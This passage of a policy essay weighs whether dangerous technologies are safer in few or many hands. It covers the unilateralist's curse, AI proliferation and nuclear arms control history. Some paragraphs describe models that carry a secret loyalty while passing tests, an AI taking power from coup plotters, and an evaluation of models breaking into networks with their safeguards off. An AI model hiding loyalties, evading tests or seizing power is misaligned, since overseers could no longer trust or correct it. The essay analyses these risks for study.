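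In their model, each agent estimates an action's true value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead. The same formula as before puts the chance that at least one agent does so at about 50 per cent with four agents, 79 per cent with nine and 97 per cent with twenty. The risk grows because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest of twenty estimates is likely to be much too high. This happens even though the agents are not biased and their average estimate tends to become more accurate as the group grows.

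The release of rabbits in Australia is a famous case. Many landowners could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm. The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be another case. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany might be working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call his decision to tell them a mistake, but it shows that fear of a rival can persuade a reluctant person to spread a dangerous idea.

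The curse is easy to avoid if the agents can agree on a procedure. With five agents and the figures above, a majority vote that everyone respects cuts the chance that somebody wrongly acts from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. Agents who can't talk to each other can still reduce the danger by acting only when the case for acting looks very strong. A vote is harder to arrange among hundreds of holders than among nine, particularly if some hide. Rival states may refuse to accept the result even if they know exactly who the other holders are.

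The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic member can block it, as any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can with its veto. If more governments hold a catastrophic capability, more of them may be able to block an agreement that would make them all safer.

One objection is that people who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong to do so. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this argument. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour those who acted alone, perhaps because people in the past were too deferential, but suspect that we remember the successes better than the failures.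 A society can also survive a bad leak and learn from it, so it can accept many such failures for each success, but even one engineered pandemic would be too many.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are helpful inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because we can't put a ball back.

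The hypothesis is that some future level of technology will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
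3. People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. That would be a global catastrophe, though not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

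In the best-known example, Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't keep the secret for long, because others would discover it too. Banning physics research would only delay the problem, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass. Before long, somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for money, or just to see what would happen. In reality, a bomb requires fissile material that is hard to make, and Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

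This is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which so many people can cause destruction that even very rare motives become dangerous. Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon. Ten thousand holders chosen at random would have only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, but the world's 8 billion people would include about 8,000. With these invented figures, malice becomes a serious problem at much larger numbers of holders than accidents do. The real threshold could be lower, because people who want to do great harm try harder than others to get the means.

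The threshold also depends on how much damage one successful attack does. Bostrom thinks civilisation might survive if a semi-skilled team of five could build one crude nuclear bomb in a year, since most cities would probably escape destruction. If such a team could make a disease that killed billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

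Bostrom also describes the opposite danger, a Type-2a vulnerability, in which only powerful actors can cause devastation but they have strong reasons to do so. His example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Neither superpower could then be sure of being able to retaliate, and fear of the other could drive either to attack first. He notes that a handful of holders would not be very alarming if only one in a million would ever launch a first strike. The danger is much greater when ordinary motives, such as wanting to avoid being attacked, favour launching one.

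The vulnerable world hypothesis includes this case for fearing a few powerful rivals, although people often cite it as an argument against spread. The two cases call for different remedies. Powerful states with reasons to attack need a way to settle disputes and enforce agreements. If millions of people could destroy a city, Bostrom argues, civilisation would need constant worldwide surveillance to stop them. Such a system could create an extreme concentration of power, because whoever ran it would have enormous control over everyone else.

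### Who has tried to end the world?

Terrorists are the obvious candidates for Bostrom's destructive few. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) found no group with both the will and the means to end humanity. They conclude that the ambition of terrorist groups "has historically vastly outweighed their capability", and rate the chance of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero.

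Kallenborn and Ackerman's explanation partly answers the argument from large numbers. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want everyone dead. But for now an individual is far less likely to succeed than a group, and most members of a group would have to share the wish. Very few ideologies could persuade them, and the three main candidates the pair identify are already in Torres's typology: apocalyptic belief, ecological extremism and the wish to end all suffering. Even some of these believers want survivors. A radical group called RISE hoped to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of the enlightened, so a weapon that left the planet uninhabitable would have defeated its purpose.

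In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that explicitly wanted to end suffering by ending humanity. Two years later an attacker bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs with conventional explosives. Jehn links the attack to "efilism", an ideology opposed to birth and, in its extreme form, to life itself. Jehn also cites research by Justin Meggitt, who warns against taking apocalyptic language at face value, since groups such as Islamic State have used it to recruit members or keep them from leaving when times were hard.

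Terrorists could also cause a catastrophe without a catastrophic weapon of their own. Kallenborn and Ackerman doubt that any group could ever get enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity, but a group might trick states into using theirs. It could hack an early-warning system to simulate an attack, or bomb one nuclear power and plant evidence against another. Such a plot would be unreliable, and would probably work only if the two states were already close to war. A friendlier relationship between Washington and Moscow would therefore reduce the danger from such plots as well as the danger from the rivalry itself.

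Two other routes need less skill but more luck. Terrorists could sabotage an effort to prevent a disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, though this would matter only if an asteroid were on its way. An ordinary attack might also provoke a disastrous response. For example, a government hunting the attackers might hurriedly remove the safeguards from a very powerful AI.

All of this is good evidence that small groups pose little existential risk today, but much weaker evidence that they will pose little once the means are widely available. Torres points out that some people would become dangerous only then, so we shouldn't expect to find them by looking at past attacks. In the risk-chain model described earlier, too, weak actors matter little until technology removes some of the steps. But because no past record could count against this argument, it needs other support, such as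 signs that the means are spreading.

### How AI spreads

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, partly because each new nuclear state needs its own fissile material. Once an AI model exists, no comparable material limits its spread. Kembery (2024) argues in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that most plans for controlling AI assume a few companies with enormous, visible data centres. Models that are smaller, easier to hide or free to download would undermine those plans.

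Falling costs are the slowest of these routes but the hardest to stop. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of language ability halves about every eight months. Another, from the Center for a New American Security, includes cheaper hardware and finds that training costs fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6 million in two years and $100,000 in five. Kembery accepts that the trend could slow.

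The most advanced AI models can therefore stay in two countries while any fixed level of ability reaches thousands of people. If attackers need to outwit defenders, a five-year-old model may be of little use, because the defenders will have something much better. But if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a deadly pathogen, it remains enough however good the newest models are. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, adds that cheap AI matters most where expertise is the main obstacle. Even with an excellent AI adviser, someone would still need heavy industry to enrich uranium.

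Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, also spreads abilities. It may involve asking the stronger model tens of thousands of questions, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. In April 2026 the White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation is hard to prevent because a company can't sell access to its model without letting customers see the answers.

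Theft would be faster still. Copying a model's weights adds a new holder and leaves the owner's copy intact, whereas stealing a warhead leaves its owner with one fewer. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that if the great powers are to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, security would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but poor enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere.

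AI is also getting better at breaking into computers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. In April the institute had reported the first time any model broke into a much smaller, weakly defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

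Even so, at such prices almost anyone who had an unrestricted model of this quality could afford to run it. These two models are closed, so OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse, but that control will matter much less once an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models have recently caught up on general measures within a few months, though they may take longer in hacking. Better hacking could also help thieves steal other models, which could make other abilities spread faster.

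### Open weights in American companies

Open-weight release is the simplest way for a capability to spread, because the developer gives the model away. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The companies they examined include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

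The chairs compare this to the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying it after Congress warned them in 2012, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The chairs expect that removing Chinese models would also take years.

The report is mainly about China's influence, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophe. A delivery company that uses a Chinese model to answer customers doesn't gain a catastrophic capability. But the report shows how quickly a free and capable model can spread, even in a country whose leaders distrust its source, and how little a government may know about who has it. Nobody can list everyone who has downloaded a model, whereas officials can estimate the number of North Korea's warheads to within a few dozen.

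### The case for openness

Companies have good reasons to choose Chinese open models. The two chairs' letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists competitive abilities, lower costs and greater scope for customisation. The chairs' recommendations include building an American alternative. By September 2026, a bill to promote American open-source models was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Many of the strongest critics of Chinese open models therefore want American open models to compete with them, rather than fewer open models overall.

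Openness has three possible advantages for safety, and each has a limit.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission and on their own timetable. For closed models, the public depends on the company and the few testers it admits to do this work. Kembery adds that small models that run on a user's own device may be easier to audit and better for privacy. But people who have a model's weights don't necessarily understand them, and the House Homeland Security Committee report warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

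Open models can also strengthen defence, because most people who look for security flaws want to fix them. Suppose that everyone who has a model is equally likely to be the first to find a given flaw, so the defenders' chance of finding it first equals their share of the holders. If a thief and four licensed security firms have a closed model, that chance is 80 per cent. If an open release gives the model to 50 attackers and 950 defenders, it rises to 95 per cent.

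Openness works only if defenders can act on what they find before anyone exploits it. A software company may be able to release a fix within days, though many users will install it late. Nobody can repair the human immune system that quickly. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. The case for openness is therefore much stronger for software security than for biology, but a general-purpose model may help with both.

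The third advantage is less dependence on a few powers. A foreign government can cut off access to a model that runs in its own country's data centres, but not to a copy somebody has already downloaded. Kembery also worries that strict regulation could centralise power and let a few actors impose their values on everyone else. That would be a serious problem for anyone who fears permanent dictatorship. But even with the weights, users depend on the developer for the next version, and running a large model for millions of people takes a lot of compute, which remains highly concentrated. The House report describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says China has begun to profit from it.

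In Barnett and Scher's comparison of possible futures, the risk of misuse trades off against the risks of war and of a permanent bad regime. If governments largely leave companies alone, they rate misuse as a high risk and the other two as medium. If the United States runs a national project to build advanced AI first and control it, they rate misuse as low and the other two as high. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in both cases. These ratings are judgements by two researchers who favour an international halt, but they illustrate why measures against spread must also be judged by their effect on other risks.

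The decision to publish a model is also a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose nine developers have similar models, and publishing any of them would be as harmful as the action in the earlier example. Even if all nine care only about the public good, there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one will publish. Commercial and national rivalry could easily raise that chance. A developer that holds back can still publish later, but it can't recall the copies once it does.

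## Would it be safer if one state were far ahead?

If rivalry between a few states is the problem, one answer is to let a single state win. A state that is years ahead in a dangerous technology can stop to test it without the risk of losing its lead that it would face if it were only weeks ahead. A state with no rival might also be strong enough to shut down dangerous projects in other countries. Some people in the AI industry want a version of this. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

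### How much of a lead does caution need?

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how a lead can buy safety. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of

s = Δ / e,

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Here Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between them. The second team can overtake only by taking more risks than the leader. The leader can therefore be careful up to the point where its rival would rather lose to a fairly safe project than win with a very dangerous one. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 20 per cent, while a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

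The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety because it has nothing else to use the lead for. A real government might prefer to extend its lead. The model also defines the lead as the gap between the top project and the next one, and America's best AI companies are much closer to each other than to China's. A national lead gives them time for safety only if their government can make them all slow down together.

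A single holder also avoids the worst of the unilateralist's curse, because there is no other holder that might be more optimistic and act alone. But in the earlier example, a single holder is still about five times as likely to take the harmful action as five holders bound by a majority vote.

### The American atomic monopoly

The one real test in history is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. During that time the United States did not conquer the Soviet Union, or drop an atomic bomb on anyone after Japan's surrender. This is only limited reassurance, because the monopoly was much weaker than it sounds.

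The United States had 2 atomic bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to figures released by the Department of Energy (1993). *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes a bomber force that in 1947 had only 22 planes able to carry an atomic bomb. The force had no bombs of its own, because a civilian commission guarded them closely. A war plan from that year called for 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities, more than twice as many bombs as the country had. Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions to targets they might not have been able to find.

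The United States' nuclear monopoly did not give it a decisive advantage, because even a successful attack might not have won the war. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that bombing 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but might unite the population and make it more willing to fight.

Some Americans still wanted to strike while they could. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through the armed forces. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll argued that the country must be ready to attack before an enemy could do it significant damage. The Joint Chiefs marked the relevant paragraphs for President Truman and agreed he should consider this change in policy. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."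 When General Orvil Anderson recommended it publicly in 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the Air Force removed him from his post.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a threat instead of a surprise attack. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, shows that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and expected the Soviets to give way. By May 1948 he was less hopeful, and wrote privately that the Russians would probably not yield without a war. He thought the West had to act before the Soviet Union got the bomb, because a war while only one side had it might be short and a later one would be far worse. A monopoly that everyone expects to end therefore gives its holder a reason to attack that a permanent one would not.

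*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon, identifies a strong moral aversion to starting wars as probably the most important of several reasons for American restraint. If so, the character of the leading state matters a great deal, and another state might have behaved differently. But it is hard to separate moral restraint from military weakness. Truman had 13 bombs and 22 suitable aircraft, which gave him good practical reasons to avoid a war, so his restraint is weak evidence of what a government with a decisive advantage would do.

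### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, proposed an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed to make atomic weapons. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946.

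Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the next six months a debate in name only. The United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were in place, partly because it feared the Soviet army in Europe, and the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council made adoption impossible.

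The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American lead. As the Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains, the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme and left the United States with nuclear superiority while countries worked out the details. The United States also tested a bomb 17 days after Baruch's speech, which probably increased Soviet distrust.

A fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Late in 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning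 that it had more than enough causes.

The American nuclear monopoly neither prevented an arms race nor secured an agreement to avoid one. The American stockpile grew 85-fold before any other state had a bomb, and the Soviet Union raced to catch up, helped by secrets that spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. Even a state with no nuclear rival may build up its arsenal because it expects to face one later.

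An AI monopoly could turn out differently from the nuclear one. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating, and that AI has no obvious point at which further gains stop mattering much. A state that came second in AI might therefore never catch up, as the Soviet Union did in nuclear weapons. However, AI is an easier field to enter than nuclear weapons were, and private companies do most of the development, so a government might find it harder to keep its lead.

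### The road to a single holder

A world where only one state held the technology might be safe, but rivals who were falling behind might attack the leader's project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman suggest that these rivals might try a limited cyberattack or conventional missile strike, hoping the leader would not risk nuclear war in response. They cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The results of such games depend on the rules and players, so this is only modest evidence. Tighter security may not help much, because moving all the work into a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

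How much this matters depends on how long the safer world would last. Suppose that two rivals carry a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a single holder only 0.1 per cent, but that moving from two to one carries a one-off risk of 20 per cent. It would then take about 56 years for the lower yearly risk to make up for the transition. With a one-off risk of 2 per cent, it would take about five. (All of these numbers are invented.)

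The winner would also have to avoid serious mistakes. When several developers have comparable systems, one may spot a flaw that another has missed, or help to contain a system that has escaped. A system with a decisive advantage would by definition be stronger than every other country's armed forces and AI systems combined, so if its makers lost control of it, nobody else could stop it.

### A tyranny without end

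A state that dominated all others could also rule them, perhaps forever. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside extinction. Even if nobody died, humanity would lose most of its possible futures if people could never again change their government, correct its mistakes or try another way of living. If one government had permanently imposed its values on the whole world in 1700, slavery might still be legal everywhere.

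A permanent tyranny would have to be far more stable than past states. The states in Kemp's historical dataset lasted 326 years on average. A regime with a constant yearly chance of falling that matched this average would have about a 5 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to be over 4,000 times lower. A tyranny that lasted 1,000 years and then fell would be a catastrophe, but humanity might recover from it.

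People who take the danger seriously think AI could lower the odds this far because it could remove the usual causes of a regime's fall. Tyrannies have ended when foreign armies defeated them, when subjects rebelled, when soldiers changed sides, or when the ruler died and the heirs quarrelled. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI could watch for rebels, do the soldiers' work, and keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Nobody has seen this tried with such tools, so we can only guess whether anything could keep a society unchanged for so long.

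The result might also not be so bad. AI might create so much wealth that even a slightly generous ruler could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost, which would be far better than extinction. But everyone would then depend on the ruler's goodwill and have no way to restore it if they lost it.

### Who controls the leading state?

Only a few people in the leading country might control its most dangerous capabilities. The clearest case is the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, Truman told the army not to drop another atomic bomb without the president's express authority, which kept the decision away from the generals. During the Cold War, sole authority also came to let the president respond within minutes to a surprise attack.

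Officers who receive a launch order check that it comes from the president, and missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can fire. No one else has to approve the president's decision. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, but they would have very little time to judge whether an order was lawful. In 1974, near the end of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Schlesinger had no legal power to block a launch, so this safeguard depended on commanders choosing to check with him.

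AI could remove that kind of safeguard from far more than nuclear weapons. In *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. When hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need far fewer soldiers and officials.

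Suppose a plotter needs the help of 20 commanders, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1 per cent. If obedient machines replace all but three of them, the plotter's chance rises to 51 per cent. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join the side they expect to win, so a coup that needs 20 of them has a better than 1 per cent chance of success. Needing so many is still an obstacle.

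Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A president or a company's chief executive could demand AI systems that obey them personally instead of the law or the institution. Somebody could train a secret loyalty into a model that still passes its tests, and an army might install it without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

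An AI system with this much power would need constitutional principles that took priority over its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman compare this to soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders. Writing those principles is a political task as well as a technical one, and a rushed, secret project leaves little time for it.

A coup could also fail in a way that is worse for everyone, if the plotters' AI had goals of its own and took power instead. A comment on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would make this much easier, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it under control.

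### The wrong person in charge

Althaus and Baumann are especially concerned about malevolent leaders, meaning people with strongly psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits. Such people may be more drawn to power than others, and more ruthless in getting it.

Suppose one ruler in 20 is malevolent. At any time, nine holders would have a 37 per cent chance of including at least one such ruler, and a single holder would have a 5 per cent chance. Over ten successive rulers, however, the single holder's chance of having at least one rises to 40 per cent. If that ruler can make their rule permanent, no better ruler will follow. With nine holders, the other eight could at least deter a malevolent ruler, who would also eventually die or lose office.

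Democratic institutions can lower these odds by keeping such people out of office or limiting what they can do. Someone plotting an AI-enabled coup in the United States would face courts, Congress, state governments, a free press and a military that swears loyalty to the constitution. Successful coups in rich, long-established democracies are very rare, partly because so many people would refuse to cooperate, but Davidson and colleagues expect AI to weaken that protection.

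A second reply is that governments adopt technology slowly. An army can't replace its soldiers with robots overnight, and legislators would have years to demand systems that refuse unlawful orders. This is a good reason to expect some warning. The argument is weaker if a plotter needs to control only a capital city and its communications, or if fear of a foreign rival persuades the government to automate its forces quickly. Secret loyalties would also be a danger in systems that a government adopted slowly and for ordinary reasons.

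The third reply is that several companies have similar models. If one company's chief executive tried to seize power, the government could turn to the other companies for help, and those companies might also find a hidden loyalty in their competitor's model. At present this protects against a coup by a company, but it does less against a president who can pressure all of them. The protection would also disappear if the government merged the companies into a national project, which is one of the more obvious ways to put a country far ahead. Competition between companies also makes a race more likely, so a policy to end the race could make a coup easier.

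### From several holders to two, and from two to one

The table sets out how each danger is likely to change, assuming that the holders are states.

| Danger | From several holders to two | From two holders to one |
|---|---|---|
| War between holders | Fewer pairs could fight, but the last two may be the worst enemies | Ends, if the world survives the transition |
| Racing | Falls in most models, rises in Polborn's example | Falls, though companies and would-be holders may still race |
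| Accidents and theft | Fall if each holder is no more careless than before | Fall again |
| A mistake that nobody else can correct | Rises a little | Rises sharply |
| Permanent tyranny | Rises a little | Rises sharply |

The balance differs between technologies. An atomic monopoly would be hard to turn into permanent rule, because a state can't govern cities with weapons that only destroy them. A monopoly on pathogens is barely realistic, because the work needs no scarce material and a state could stay the only holder only by watching laboratories all over the world. With AI, ending a race offers the largest potential gain, but a monopoly also carries the greatest danger of tyranny, because a state could use the systems that defeated a rival to help police its population.

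For AI, the case for a lead is much stronger than the case for dominance. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and a larger lead adds no safety. Each further gain makes rivals more frightened and gives the people in charge more power to abuse. A state that was about a year ahead and used the time for testing could get most of the benefit without threatening anyone's survival. But its rivals would have to believe that it meant to stop there, and the Soviet Union did not believe this of the United States in 1946.

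## Is a dangerous technology easier to control when few states hold it?

States that don't trust a leader to restrain itself could agree on limits for everyone instead. The main argument for concentration is that a few states can agree on such limits and enforce them more easily than many can. Two governments can bargain directly, watch each other closely and punish cheating by leaving the deal. If the technology needs a scarce input, such as enriched uranium or advanced chips, the states that supply it can refuse to sell to newcomers.

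### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson gave part of the explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a state can pay 10 for a safety measure that brings a total benefit of 30, split equally among the holders. With two holders, the state that pays gets back 15, so it gains even if the other contributes nothing. With five, it gets back only 6, so each holder waits for another to pay.

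The political scientist Kenneth Oye applied similar reasoning to governments in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985). As a group grows, it becomes harder to find terms that suit everyone, notice who is cheating, and punish only the cheater. If two states agree to stop building a weapon and one cheats, the other can respond by building again, but in an agreement among twenty states, that response would also threaten the eighteen that kept their word.

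Oye also argued that states cooperate more readily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 a year to each of two states. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival finds out, and 1 a year after that because the agreement has collapsed. If each state values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, a state gains by cheating only if it can hide it for at least seven years. If undetected cheating is worth 20 a year instead of 5, two years is enough, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner when the technology is more valuable.

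But the few holders may also be the rivals with the most to lose, and governments that fear each other care about who gains more from a deal. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If the United States cares only about the difference, it sees a loss of 2 and refuses. Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, showed in 1991 that this obstacle is greatest with only two states. If the United States worries equally about a third state that gains nothing, its rivals gain 2.5 on average, less than its own 3, so it accepts. Two states may therefore struggle to agree on terms even if they can easily monitor each other.

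### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states with them promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

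The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record doesn't fit the small-group theory very well. More than 180 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has joined as a non-nuclear state and gone on to test a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the non-nuclear states' nuclear material, and exporting countries coordinate controls on sensitive equipment. The five recognised nuclear states have a weaker record on their own promise to pursue disarmament. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War weapons, but all five still have arsenals and several plan to enlarge them.

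The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years or so, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia had objected in 2022 to wording about a Ukrainian power station that its troops occupied. Any member could have blocked agreement, because the conference works by consensus, but the United States or Russia, the two largest holders of nuclear weapons, was a party to the decisive dispute each time.

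The five recognised holders cooperated at the 2026 conference to protect themselves. According to Flatoff and Kimball, they worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The final version no longer mentioned a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a successor to New START, or human control over nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the five's resistance to serious disarmament talks and the war in Iran. The five's cooperation fits Olson's argument that small groups are good at organising for their own benefit, often at the expense of a larger group.

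All the treaty's legal obligations remain in force after a failed conference. But if governments without nuclear weapons conclude that nuclear-armed states will never disarm, they have less reason to keep their own commitments, and the treaty could weaken over time.

### From two nuclear superpowers to three

Inspections under New START stopped even though the treaty had only two members, which should have made it easier to keep. The 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads each, according to DW. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sides made 18 inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. President Putin halted them in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

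New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its main limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Russia's foreign minister then said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Nothing else has replaced the treaty. Russia can withdraw its promise at any time, and nobody inspects either side.

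The Trump administration wanted a new treaty that would include China and also cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refused to join, saying that the United States and Russia, the two largest holders, had to make cuts first. Adding a third state can also make it impossible to find limits that everyone accepts. Two rivals can agree on equal numbers, but if the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States, no limits can satisfy both unless China has none.

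This is good evidence for the concentration argument, but China's rise doesn't explain everything. The inspections stopped because of hostility between the United States and Russia, and the United States could have accepted Russia's offer without China's consent.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, which was a small sign of movement. But by Trump's account, China still wants the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its own build-up.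 That would leave the United States with about 1,700, well over twice China's current 620.

### The attacks on Iran

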